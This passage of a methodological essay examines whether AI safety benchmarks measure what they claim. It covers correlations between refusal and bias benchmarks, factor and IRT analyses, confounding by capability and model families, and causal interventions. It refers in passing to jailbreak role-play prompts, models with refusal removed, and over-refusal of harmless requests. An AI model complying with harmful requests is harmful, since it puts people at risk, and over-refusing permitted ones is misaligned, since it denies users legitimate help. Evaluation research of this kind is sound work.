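Saturation can hide agreement between two tests of the same construct, because the order of models near the ceiling is largely noise. Wang and colleagues found this when they put forbidden requests to 22 models inside a well-known role-play prompt. Half of the models refused every request. After adjustment for general knowledge, the scores correlated 0.50 with scores on AgentHarm, which tests whether AI agents carry out harmful tasks. When the researchers averaged the results over three such prompts, no model was at the ceiling and the correlation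 rose to 0.72.

A saturated dataset may still be valid. It could reveal that a model has lost its tendency to refuse, for example after careless further training, but it can no longer rank the models that pass nearly everything.

### Do benchmarks of the same concept agree?

Desai and colleagues made the most extensive comparison of safety benchmarks. It covered 53 models from 31 families, with open models ranging from half a billion to 685 billion parameters. Before comparing rankings, they removed four saturated benchmarks and four on which models lost marks for the form of their answers, which left 48. On one of those last four, models had to reply with a single word, although 52 of the questions had two-word answers, and 47 models scored zero on all 52.

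The average correlation between benchmarks of the same capability concept was 0.29 higher than between benchmarks of the same safety concept. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many pairs of benchmarks with the same label had correlations near or below zero. A comparison based on IRT gave a similar result. For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues fitted one version that gives each model a single trait level for both benchmarks and another that gives it a separate level for each. They then tested how well each version predicted held-out answers, measured as the chance that it gives a higher probability of passing to a randomly chosen pass than to a randomly chosen fail. Separate trait levels improved this measure only slightly, but the improvement was clearly larger for pairs within a safety concept (0.032) than for pairs within a capability concept (0.012).

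The weak agreement has several possible explanations. Some of the benchmarks may be poor measures, or their makers may mean different things by "bias" or "refusal". The concept may also be a composite, like the Apgar score that Desai and colleagues mention, which adds up five signs of a newborn baby's health that need not correlate with each other. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* goes further and calls validity across safety benchmarks "ill-posed" because they target different kinds of harm. This is a reasonable defence of the individual benchmarks, but if two refusal benchmarks need not agree, a high score on either supports a claim about the kind of request it contains, not about refusal in general.

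Among capability benchmarks, those of reasoning correlated about as strongly with those of knowledge as with one another, so the two labels did not correspond to different rankings of models. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks of other safety concepts, though the average difference was only 0.04.

Desai and colleagues then tested whether particular benchmarks had the wrong label. Their statistic is a benchmark's average absolute correlation with a proposed concept minus its average absolute correlation with its present concept. For BBQ's accuracy score, labelled "bias", the statistic in favour of "reasoning" was 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't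 enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. The result is probably also partly due to the accuracy score averaging ambiguous questions with disambiguated ones, since accuracy on the disambiguated ones closely tracked capability in 2024. The mislabelling matters in practice because OpenAI and Anthropic used BBQ accuracy as their only bias benchmark when they released GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, respectively.

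The same test favoured relabelling the fairness section of the DecodingTrust suite from "bias" to "knowledge", with a statistic of 0.14. The researchers got the idea for this change from the same correlations they used to test it, which weakens the result. As a control, they tried relabelling OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, as a capability benchmark. The statistics were between −0.62 and −0.52, so the original label fitted far better.

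The study also measured method effects. For pairs of benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, Desai and colleagues fitted the regression

correlation of the pair = β₀ + β₁ × same concept + β₂ × same format

with three formats, which were multiple choice, short answers matched to a key, and free responses graded by a language model. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they distinguished only between benchmarks with a language-model judge and all the others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058.

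How two benchmarks are scored appears to predict whether they agree better than what they are supposed to measure, but format and concept overlap heavily in this set. Almost all the refusal benchmarks use a judge, while the reasoning and comprehension benchmarks do not. The second regression can separate format from concept only through a multiple-choice refusal benchmark and the similarity of reasoning and comprehension. The refusal benchmark did rank models more like other multiple-choice tests, but the study had already found reasoning and comprehension hard to tell apart.

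A comparison among bias benchmarks is more convincing because it comes closer to the crossed design that Campbell and Fiske proposed. Scores for different groups on the same benchmark, such as BBQ's gender and race scores, correlated more strongly than scores for the same group on different benchmarks, by 0.72 on average. If the benchmarks measured gender bias and racial bias as distinct properties, scores for the same group on different benchmarks should have had the stronger correlation.

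These findings do not seem to depend on older models or on a single judge. Desai and colleagues repeated the analysis for models released before October 2024 and for later ones. The gap in agreement between capability and safety concepts was 0.21 among the earlier models and 0.38 among the later ones. Replacing the default judge on four benchmarks changed the main results by at most 0.06.

### Three factors in eight benchmarks

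Without relying on the labels, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues gave eight safety benchmarks, with about 5,000 usable items, to 192 models and used item response theory (IRT) to estimate each model's trait level on each benchmark. For the 134 models with complete results, they then used factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying traits that could reproduce the correlations between the eight estimates. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

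They called the first factor refusal strictness. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, a similar benchmark, correlated 0.89 on it, and an over-refusal benchmark lay at its opposite end. This agreement is much closer than the average within Desai and colleagues' refusal group. The two results are compatible, because in both studies some refusal benchmarks did not group with the rest. Do-Not-Answer, another set of harmful requests, grouped with TruthfulQA in a second factor, called truthfulness, which was almost unrelated to refusal strictness. AdvBench grouped with a benchmark of health questions in a third factor, called contextual harm.

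The third factor may be partly a method effect. Of the eight benchmarks, only AdvBench and the health benchmark identified refusals by searching responses for set phrases, and AdvBench's content has no obvious connection with health. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that their names for the factors summarise the groupings and are not validated constructs. They also could not clearly choose between two and three factors. When they fitted multidimensional IRT directly to the items, one common criterion favoured two dimensions, but adding a third still improved predictions for models left out of the fitting. Every criterion they used rejected the idea that all eight benchmarks measure a single kind of safety.

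### One trait or several in HarmBench

Even HarmBench, which agrees well with SORRY-Bench, may measure more than one thing. Stewart and colleagues analysed the results of 81 models on 398 HarmBench items. Half of the items are direct harmful requests, a quarter put the request in a longer scenario, and the rest ask for copyrighted text. They fitted versions of IRT to 80% of the responses and used them to predict the rest. They measured the errors by log-loss, which is lower when a version gives higher probabilities to the actual responses.

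The best version with one trait had a log-loss of 0.322, while a version with three traits, one for each kind of item, had a log-loss of 0.258. The typical probability given to the actual response rose from about 72% to 77%. The three-trait version did better in all five random divisions of the data, and also when the researchers gave every item the same discrimination. Predicting the overall pass rate of 67% for every response would give a log-loss of about 0.63. One trait, together with differences between items, removes about half of that error, and separating three traits removes about another tenth of it.

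The copyright items were the most distinct. Trait levels for direct requests and scenarios correlated at 0.785, while trait levels for copyright correlated at 0.451 with direct requests and 0.603 with scenarios. Stewart and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison without the copyright items. A two-trait model still predicted better than a one-trait model, with a log-loss of 0.278 against 0.293, but the difference is small, and they do not claim it establishes two separate constructs.

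They also examined whether models from different developers respond differently to particular items. If HarmBench measures only a tendency to refuse, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model with the same estimated tendency should have the same chance of passing any given item. This is measurement invariance between developers, rather than between people and models as before. They compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models, grouped into three bands by estimated tendency. They set a threshold for chance differences by simulating 5,000 sets of results in which the developer had no effect.

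When Stewart and colleagues used a single overall score, 13 items exceeded the threshold. Only 1 did when they used separate estimates for direct requests, scenarios and copyright. Much of the apparent difference between developers on those items may have come from combining unlike items in one score. For example, if one model is stricter about copyright and another about everything else, they could have the same total but look mismatched on individual items. But the separate estimates are based on the same items being tested and can hide real differences between developers, so Stewart and colleagues do not rule out such differences.

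They took their standard from the causal account of Borsboom and colleagues, but say they tested only whether a single construct exists. Because that test failed, they considered it unnecessary to test whether the construct produces the scores. That reasoning is enough to reject the claim that the HarmBench score reflects only one tendency, but a tendency to refuse could still exist and affect the score. The causal account allows an attribute to affect a test alongside other influences, and we would expect the strong correlation between direct requests and scenarios if a shared tendency caused most of the responses. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to alter the tendency and see which item scores change.

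### Redundancy, mislabelling and mixed scores

Cross-model evidence is good at detecting redundancy. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench have a correlation of 0.89, which means they share about 79% of their variation, so a suite that averages them in with other benchmarks gives refusal strictness extra weight. Ren and colleagues found that two sets of questions used in research on supervising very capable models had capabilities correlations of 77.7% and 88.8%, and described them as redundant with capability tests. Items within a benchmark can be redundant too. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reproduced the rankings from HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and an over-refusal benchmark, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94, by choosing about ten items for each model based on its earlier answers. Such a test is short enough to run repeatedly during training, but it has the same faults as the full benchmark in what it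 measures.

Mislabelled benchmarks have become easier to find because Desai and colleagues have published their results for every item, which took about 1,050 hours on high-end graphics processors to collect. The developer of a new bias benchmark can run it on some of the same models and check whether its ranking of them is closer to the rankings from existing bias benchmarks or to those from reasoning tests. If it is closer to those from reasoning tests, the developer can look through the items for the cause before anyone uses the score to compare models.

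Correlations can also reveal when a total score combines opposing traits. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged scores from HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and an over-refusal benchmark on which strict models do badly. The three scores had an average correlation of −0.18, and a ranking based on 25 well-chosen items had a correlation of only 0.79 with the combined ranking. Reversing the over-refusal score raised these figures to 0.78 and 0.96. The reversed total is a coherent measure of strictness, but it would be a poor measure of safety because it also rewards models for refusing harmless requests. Evaluators can use correlations to see which scores belong together, but they still have to judge which traits are desirable.

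## Why correlations across models can mislead

Two benchmarks may rank models similarly because both scores depend on the construct, or on something else that differs between models. Scores that depend on the same construct may also be uncorrelated, if other influences push them in opposite directions. A statistical model with one construct and one confounder can produce both results.

### A construct and a confounder

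Suppose that a refusal benchmark gives a score Y and a second refusal measure gives a score Z. Both may depend on the construct T, here the tendency to refuse harmful requests, and on general capability C:

Y = aT + bC + error

Z = cT + dC + error

The coefficients a and c express how strongly the scores respond to the construct, while b and d express how strongly they respond to capability. T and C are independent and each has a variance of 1. The two errors are unrelated to each other and to T and C, and are just large enough to give Y and Z a variance of 1 as well. The correlation between Y and Z is then the average of their product. Multiplying out gives acT² + bdC² + (ad + bc)TC, plus terms that contain an error. T² and C² average 1 and every other product averages 0, so

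correlation of Y and Z = ac + bd

If a = c = 0 and b = d = 0.8, the correlation is 0.64. Many researchers would accept that as convergent evidence, although neither score depends on the construct. If a = b = c = 0.6 and d = −0.6, the correlation is 0.36 − 0.36 = 0, although both scores depend on the construct. This could happen if one benchmark used disguised requests that only capable models recognised as harmful, while the other used elaborate role-play that only capable models could follow well enough to misbehave.

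A validity claim is about a, the amount Y would rise if an intervention raised T by one standard deviation and left C unchanged. The correlation gives one equation with four unknowns, so it can't determine a on its own. With many benchmarks, factor analysis can estimate how many influences the scores share, but the correlations don't show which influence is the construct.

Any other shared influence adds another product to the sum. If two benchmarks use the same judge, and its preference for certain responses affects each score with a coefficient of 0.5, the correlation rises by 0.25. The similarity that Desai and colleagues found between benchmarks with the same scoring format may partly arise this way. Contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data, also raises the correlation if it raises both scores.

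### Controlling for capability

If a researcher has measured capability, a partial correlation estimates how Y and Z would correlate among models of equal capability:

partial r = (r(Y,Z) − r(Y,C) × r(Z,C)) / √((1 − r(Y,C)²)(1 − r(Z,C)²))

This works well in the invented examples, where the misleading correlation of 0.64 becomes (0.64 − 0.64)/0.36 = 0 and the misleading correlation of zero becomes (0 + 0.36)/0.64, or about 0.56.

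Controlling for capability is an incomplete correction when capability is measured imperfectly. If a capabilities score correlates 0.9 with true capability, the benchmarks that don't measure the construct each correlate 0.72 with the score, and a partial correlation of 0.25 remains between them. Nothing in the data would distinguish this remainder from the effect of a small shared construct.

Controlling for capability can also remove part of the construct. A model has to understand a disguised request to see that it is harmful, so the tendency to refuse such requests (T) may depend on capability (C). Suppose that T correlates 0.6 with C, and that two benchmarks each measure T with a coefficient of 0.8 and measure nothing else. Their correlation of 0.64 comes entirely from the construct, but controlling for C reduces it to 0.53. This partial correlation suits the claim that one model is safer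 than others of equal capability, but not the claim that it is safer overall.

Adjusting for capabilities may even create a correlation. Cautious models sometimes refuse questions on knowledge tests and lose marks for it. Suppose that knowledge and the tendency to refuse are independent, and that a capabilities score correlates 0.8 with knowledge and −0.4 with refusal. Among models with the same capabilities score, those that refuse more tend to have more knowledge, which offsets the marks they lose. Knowledge and refusal then have a partial correlation of 0.58, and a benchmark that measured only knowledge would look like a measure of refusal. Researchers therefore need some idea of what causes a variable before they adjust for it.

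Part of the correlation between capability benchmarks can come from differences in model size. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 reasoning tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he removed the part of each score that the number of parameters predicted. In a factor analysis of the raw scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance, and Kearns interpreted it as a proxy for size. When he transformed the scores to undo their flattening near the top and bottom of the scale, the largest factor accounted for only 41%, whether or not the analysis included size. Transforming the scores thus seems to have affected the largest factor more than controlling for size did.

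*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used release date in place of parameter counts, which developers of leading models rarely publish. On twelve benchmarks, release date explained about half the variation in the leading factor. Adjusting for it reduced that factor's share of common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the 95% interval for the change ran from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. Later models differ in data, algorithms and training, so the adjustment also removes real progress. Release date is an obvious confounder for safety benchmarks because newer models tend to be more capable and have often had different safety training. Comparing models released at about the same time avoids this problem but leaves a smaller sample. Two correlational tests can also support opposite conclusions from the same data. Zhu found that four benchmarks of economically valuable work formed no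 factor of their own, yet several factors predicted scores on those benchmarks better than a single index did.

### Related models

The usual formulas for the uncertainty of a correlation assume that each model is a separate draw from a population. But many models are fine-tuned from the same base weights, trained on overlapping data, or built by one developer with one set of safety policies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 349 models on a public leaderboard, sharing a developer was associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement, and sharing an architecture with about 8 points more. In a set of 71 models, two related Llama models gave the same answer 97% of the time when both were wrong.

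The loss of information can be large. Suppose that fifty models come from ten families of five, and that family accounts for a share f of the variation in each of two benchmarks. If the benchmarks are otherwise unrelated, the sample is worth roughly

effective number of models = 50 / (1 + 4f²)

When f is 0.8, the 50 models are equivalent to about 14 independent ones. Chance alone would rarely produce a correlation beyond ±0.28 among 50 independent models, but with 14 the limit is about ±0.53. A correlation of 0.4 would therefore look convincing to a researcher who counted 50 models, but unremarkable to one who allowed for model families.

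Comparing models in pairs makes the sample look even larger. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) describes training 20 variants of one base model, which form 190 pairs. It notes that these pairs are not independent observations, because each variant appears in 19 of them.

A few models can also produce a pattern that looks like a shared trait. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Beyond overall skill, the main pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on a single small model, Llama-3.2-1B. After a correction for guessing, what little remained came from that model and two pairs of near-duplicates. In Zhu's study, keeping one configuration of each base model removed only 7 of the 96 entries in the sample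 but raised the leading factor's share from 74.5% to 90.2%.

One remedy is to resample by family. The researcher randomly draws whole families with replacement, up to the number of families in the original sample, and recomputes the correlation using every model in each family drawn. Repeating this a few thousand times gives a spread of correlations, and from it an interval that accounts for the similarity of models within a family. With only four or five families, the interval is unreliable.

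Researchers also need to know which models are related, but developers do not always disclose this. PhyloLM infers ancestry from models' outputs. It treats each prompt as a gene and the first four characters of a response as the variant of that gene, then computes a genetic distance between models (*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, 2026). Family labels are only a rough guide to resemblance. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared the less common answers that 105 models gave. Of the 93 models with a relative in the sample, 56 were most similar to a relative, against about 43 expected by chance.

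Resampling corrects the uncertainty but doesn't remove any confounding. If some developers train their models to be both cautious and honest, refusal and honesty benchmarks will correlate across families, even if neither trait affects the other benchmark's scores. Linguists have the same difficulty with languages that share an ancestor. A hierarchical analysis in *Computational Typology* (2025) estimated correlations between two grammatical features separately across and within language families. It found a positive correlation across families, but the result within families was inconclusive. The same method would show whether two benchmarks still correlate among models from the same developer.

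### The range and choice of models

A correlation also depends on how much the models differ in the construct. Suppose that two refusal benchmarks both measure T with a coefficient of 0.8 and nothing else affects them except error. If the variance of T in the sample is v,

correlation = 0.64v / (0.64v + 0.36)

With v = 1, the correlation is 0.64. If the sample contains only recent models from careful developers, and T varies half as widely (v = 0.25), the correlation falls to 0.31. If the researcher adds some models that refuse almost everything or almost nothing, and T varies twice as widely (v = 4), the correlation rises to 0.88. The benchmarks respond to the construct equally well in all three samples. A weak correlation in a narrow range is therefore poor evidence against a benchmark, and a few extreme models may account for much of a strong correlation.

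Researchers usually study whatever models are available, and availability can depend on the properties being measured. Kearns doubts that language models form a population in the usual statistical sense, partly because companies may release only those that do well in internal tests, and partly because the set of models changes so quickly. Such selection can distort even the sign of a correlation. Suppose safety and capability are unrelated among all the models developers train, but developers release only those whose standardised scores on the two add up to more than zero. Among the released models, safety and capability would correlate at about −0.47, because a model that was poor on one measure had to be good on the other. Partial correlations and resampling cannot supply the missing data on unreleased models.

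### The crossed evaluation of harm benchmarks

Some of these problems come from the benchmarks rather than the models, and researchers can study them by varying the parts of a benchmark separately. Khan and Hadfield-Menell paired every scorer from five benchmarks with every set of prompts, so they could measure the effect of each. A scorer is a judge model together with its instructions, scale and threshold. A model's rate of unsafe responses had a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points when only the scorer changed and 9.9 when only the prompts changed. The scorer mattered more for 8 of the 13 models, but Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive because the sample is small. Three of the five scorers use the same judge model, GPT-4o-mini, so a more varied set of judges might disagree more.

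Scores from scorers with strict criteria varied least across prompt sets. JailbreakBench's strict scorer had a standard deviation of 5.6 points, compared with about 14 for HarmEval's and StrongREJECT's. Scorers disagreed most about responses to HarmEval's prompts, which its makers had filtered for toxic wording, and least about responses to prompts chosen because they had specific answers.

A scorer that is equally harsh on every model changes the scores but not their correlations with other scores, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell also compared rankings. They left out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer because it barely separated the models. Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models, and two models whose tendency to refuse had been removed were always among the four least safe. The models in between changed rank much more, and the ranks of one fine-tuned for finance spanned nine places. An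 overall correlation across these 13 models could therefore be high because the benchmarks agree on the safest and least safe models, even though they disagree on the models a buyer would have to choose between.

They then applied Campbell and Fiske's method, treating harm categories as traits and benchmarks as methods. In the table below, the middle column shows how well different benchmarks agreed in ranking the models on one category. The last column shows how well the rankings on that category agreed with the rankings on other categories in the same benchmark.

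| Category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
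| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

In four categories the middle figure exceeds the last, as required, but never by more than 0.03. With 13 models, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% interval from about 0.45 to 0.94 even if the models are independent, and several of the models here come from the same Llama and Qwen families. Margins this small can't show that fraud is a separate construct from malware. Correlations near 0.8 between different categories suggest instead that a general willingness to comply affects most of them. The sample also includes three models with refusal removed, which would probably comply with all kinds of requests and so raise all the correlations.

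The differences for privacy, political campaigning and hate are much larger. Khan and Hadfield-Menell read the prompts on which scorers disagreed most and found many borderline cases, such as questions about how surveillance cameras can reveal private information. Some scorers counted an explanation as harmful, while others required usable steps. Khan and Hadfield-Menell also matched categories by name only, so "privacy" may cover different things in different benchmarks. Either way, a model's privacy score on one of these benchmarks is a poor guide to how it would rank on another.

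The crossed evaluation changes parts of the benchmarks but not any model's tendency to refuse, so it cannot show which scorer measures that tendency best. A scorer whose results differ from those of the other four could be the most valid.

### Differences between models and changes within one

Even without confounders, a correlation across models describes how models differ from each other. It doesn't show that one model's score would change if that model became more inclined to refuse. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) made this point about people in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*. They argued that comparing people supports only the claim that someone less intelligent than Einstein would have scored lower on an intelligence test, not that Einstein himself would have scored lower had he been less intelligent. With height, changes within a person and differences between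 people have the same effect, since platform shoes let Einstein reach the same shelf as a taller person. Nobody had shown that this was true of intelligence.

People with the same score may reach it by different processes. Borsboom and colleagues cite simulations in which Peter Molenaar and others gave each simulated person a different factor structure. One or two factors still fitted the differences between these people very well. By the same reasoning, the refusal-strictness factor that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found across 134 models need not correspond to one adjustable quantity inside any of them.

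The philosopher Naftali Weinberger argued in 2015 that a latent variable can be a cause only if it is a cause within the individual. In *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom replied that this argument shows how strong the assumptions behind latent variable models are. If Weinberger is right, comparisons between AI models cannot establish validity on the causal account unless there is also evidence of a causal relation within each model.

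In 2004, Molenaar used the concept of ergodicity from physics to state when results carry over between a population and its members. As Hamaker and Schuurman (2025) explain in *Ergodicity in psychology*, they carry over if each individual's statistical properties stay the same over time and all individuals share those properties, including their averages. A model with fixed weights may meet the first condition better than a person does. But if a benchmark separates models, their averages differ, so the second condition fails. Two scores might still be related in a similar way across models and within each model, but researchers have to check.

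The law of total covariance shows how the levels combine when researchers score each model several times, for example with different system prompts:

cov(Y, Z) = average of cov(Y, Z) within each model + cov(model mean of Y, model mean of Z)

In the invented data below, each cell gives the percentage of harmful requests a model refused, followed by the percentage of harmless ones.

| | Permissive prompt | Usual prompt | Cautious prompt |
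|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70, 25 | 75, 30 | 80, 35 |
| Model B | 80, 15 | 85, 20 | 90, 25 |
| Model C | 90, 5 | 95, 10 | 100, 15 |

Within each model, caution raises refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, and the covariance is 16.7. Across the models' averages it is −66.7, because model C distinguishes harmful from harmless requests better than model A does, so the total covariance is −50. Revelle and Wilt (2017), in *Analyzing dynamic data*, give the equivalent formula for correlations, which weights each level's correlation by its share of the variation. Here 20% of the variation in each score is within models and 80% is between them, so the overall correlation is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.60. A study that scored each model once, with its usual prompt, would find a correlation of −1. A developer who relied on that correlation to change a model would expect a cautious prompt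 to reduce over-refusal, but the prompt would increase it.

Such reversals occur in real data. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) tested whether how similarly a model represents two languages predicts how well it can recognise names in one after learning to do so in the other. Within three models, each tested on 132 language pairs, the correlations were 0.60, 0.37 and 0.51. When all the results were pooled, the correlation was −0.18, because the model with the highest average similarity had the worst average performance.

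Researchers have to test the same model under several conditions to estimate the within-model part for a safety benchmark, and the estimate depends on what they vary. For instance, rewording the requests may make them easier or harder to recognise as harmful without changing the model's inclination to refuse.

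## What an intervention must achieve to count as validity evidence

An intervention supports a benchmark's validity only if it changes the score by changing the construct. Almost any change to a model affects some scores. A refusal score can rise because the model has become more inclined to refuse harmful requests, but it can also rise because the model no longer understands the requests, or because its answers now begin with an apology that the judge mistakes for a refusal. Philosophers of causation have specified the conditions an intervention must meet to rule out alternative explanations like these, and psychologists have long experience with interventions that don't meet them.

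### Setting a variable from outside

Most recent work on causal inference uses an account of interventions developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the philosopher James Woodward and others. On this account, X causes Y if Y would change when someone sets X from outside, in a way that affects Y only through X. Scheines, in *The Similarity of Causal Inference in Experimental and Non-Experimental Studies*, explains the idea with graphs in which an arrow runs from each cause to its direct effects. An intervention is a new variable that has no causes in the graph and only one arrow out of it, which points to X. An ideal intervention completely determines X, so one deletes every other arrow into X and keeps the arrows out of X. For example, in a trial of the herb St John's wort for depression, a coin toss might decide whether each participant receives the herb or a placebo. A participant's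 enthusiasm for alternative medicine, which could also affect recovery, then has no influence on who takes the herb.

A correlation between X and Y can arise because X affects Y, because Y affects X, or because something else affects both. An ideal intervention on X leaves only the first explanation for any change in Y. In the earlier example, two scores correlated at 0.64 only because both depended on general capability, and neither would change if a researcher could raise only the tendency to refuse.

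*Causal complexity and psychological measurement* (Eronen, 2024) keeps one part of Borsboom and colleagues' causal account as a minimum condition for measurement: the attribute must be among the causes of the outcome. If the two merely share a cause, the outcome stops tracking the attribute as soon as the attribute changes for some other reason. Eronen accepts that a measure can fail this condition and still be useful for prediction, as a barometer predicts storms without being affected by them. Such a benchmark might help a buyer choose among existing models, but it would be of little use to a developer who wants to know whether a change in training has made a model safer, because that change may itself break the correlation.

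However, researchers cannot set a construct directly. They can change a system prompt, a model's activations or its weights, and hope that this changes the model's tendency to refuse. An experiment can show convincingly that the prompt changed the score without showing that the tendency to refuse was involved. Psychologists face this problem with ego depletion, a supposed state of weakened self-control that they try to produce with tiring tasks. *On the Statistical Analysis of Experiments With Manipulation Checks* argues that the effect of the task is usually a biased estimate of the effect of the state, and that the bias can go in either direction.

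### Three parts of a score change

Suppose that a score depends on the construct T and on other traits O₁, O₂ and so on. An intervention then changes the score by

change in score = aΔT + Σⱼ bⱼΔOⱼ + D

The first part is the effect through the construct, which is the change in T multiplied by the score's sensitivity to T. The second is the effect through other traits, such as general capability or a reluctance to answer anything. The third, D, is the direct effect on the form of the answers, which can change the score without changing any trait. In the earlier equation for coaching, the second and third parts together made up the change in the item's baseline, α.

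For example, a developer might add the instruction "Be careful, and open with an apology if a request worries you", and find that the refusal score rises by 15 points. Perhaps 5 points come from a stronger tendency to refuse harmful requests, 4 from a blanket caution that also affects harmless ones, and 6 from answers that apologise and then help anyway, which a phrase-matching judge counts as refusals. Only the first 5 points support the benchmark's validity. The other 10 are evidence that the score also responds to blanket caution and apologetic wording.

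Effects of form can be large. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) describes an experiment on moral dilemmas in which relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences. The three parts can also cancel each other out. If a prompt raises the score by 10 points through the construct and lowers it by 10 through a loss of capability, the score stays the same even though the benchmark responds to the construct.

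Economists have a similar problem when they use an instrumental variable, which affects X and has no connection with Y except through X. Scheines gives the calculation for linear relations. If the instrument changes X by α, and each unit of X changes Y by β, then the instrument changes Y by αβ. Dividing by α recovers β, even if X and Y share an unmeasured cause. Similarly, if a prompt raised the tendency to refuse by half a standard deviation and the score by 10 points, the score's sensitivity a would be 20 points per standard deviation. This holds only if the second and third parts are zero, a condition called the exclusion restriction. If 6 of the 10 points came from the form of the answers, the true sensitivity would be 4/0.5 = 8.

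Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, recommend caution about applying this method to manipulation checks, which measure whether a manipulation had its intended effect. They point out that experimenters can't directly verify the exclusion restriction from their data or generally guarantee it by design. Benchmark researchers have the further problem that they don't observe the change in T and have to estimate it from another test. However, they have the advantage of being able to give the same altered model any number of tests to look for violations of the restriction.

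### Fat-handed and ambiguous interventions

Philosophers call an intervention on X fat-handed if it changes things other than X. Scheines distinguishes two cases, where Y is the outcome. If the intervention affects Y through a third variable that researchers have measured, they can still learn something by checking whether X and Y are related when that variable is held constant. If the intervention affects Y directly, the inference from X to Y fails.

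Whether an effect counts as direct depends on which variables are in the graph. Suppose a steering vector, a direction added to the model's internal activations, makes answers open with an apology. If nobody records the apologies, their effect on the score counts as a direct effect of the vector. Once a researcher marks which answers open with an apology, the apology becomes a measured third variable, and the researcher can compare refusal rates among answers that have one and among answers that do not. This comparison can mislead because the intervention may change which requests receive an apology, but it is better than leaving the effect unmeasured.

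In *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, Eronen (2018) argues that interventions on people's minds are likely to be fat-handed and soft, and that researchers lack the conceptual tools to draw causal conclusions from them. A soft intervention influences its target without replacing the target's other causes. For instance, good news may improve a person's mood, but the weather and last night's sleep still affect it. Eronen adds that psychologists can realistically hold such confounders fixed only for groups, and that results for groups do not carry over to individuals.

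Softness is a fairly minor problem for language models. The researcher compares an altered copy with the original on the same requests, so the other causes of refusal are the same for both. The comparison also shows the effect on an individual model rather than a group average. Fat-handedness is still a problem, and it may be worse than in people. A cautious instruction can change a model's tone, answer length, reading of the request and willingness to answer harmless questions all at once.

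An intervention can also change the right variable and still have no definite effect. Spirtes and Scheines illustrate this in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* with total cholesterol, which combines a harmful kind (LDL) and a protective kind (HDL). In their invented population, where about 48% of people have heart disease, a doctor can bring a patient's total to "medium" by making LDL high and HDL low, which gives a risk of 80%, or by making HDL high and LDL low, which gives a risk of 10%. Setting total cholesterol to medium therefore has no single effect on heart disease. A randomised trial of one drug would produce one of these two figures, and its data would not show that another drug could have produced the other.

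Many safety constructs may be mixtures of this kind. A model can become more likely to refuse harmful requests because it recognises harm better or because it is more cautious once it suspects harm. The first change would help with disguised requests, while the second would mainly affect borderline ones, so an intervention's effect on a benchmark score would depend on which change it made. Similarly, Eronen observes that "impaired concentration" may refer to a blank mind, intrusive thoughts or drifting off the topic, each with different causes and effects.

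Ambiguity about how a variable is set does no harm when every way of setting it has the same result. Spirtes and Scheines change the numbers in their example so that medium cholesterol gives a risk of 30% whichever kind of cholesterol is high, and the effect becomes definite. A researcher can test for this by raising the construct in several ways, such as with a prompt, a steering vector and further training, and comparing how much the benchmark score changes for a given change in the check. If the ratios differ widely, the interventions are probably changing different things.

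### How often psychologists validate their manipulations

*Construct Validation of Experimental Manipulations in Social Psychology* (Chester and Lasko, 2021) examined 348 experimental manipulations from the 2017 issues of a leading journal. Researchers had created the great majority of them for the study at hand, without validating them beforehand. About two fifths relied on face validity alone, meaning only that they looked as if they should work. *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* adds that only a third of the 348 had a manipulation check. Most checks were a single question to the participant, such as how angry they felt, and few had been validated. The Association for Psychological Science's *New Content From Perspectives on Psychological Science* reports that experimenters both tested the manipulation and cited evidence for its validity in only 9% of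 cases.

Chester told VCU News, in *An untested foundation?*, that the manipulations' "validity is just unknown"; these figures do not show that they failed. But the figures suggest that a whole field can easily come to trust a manipulation because of its label, and researchers could trust a steering vector called "honesty" for the same reason. Chester and Lasko recommend that researchers validate a manipulation before using it, standardise its procedure, estimate the size and duration of its effects, and measure those effects on several related constructs as well as the target.

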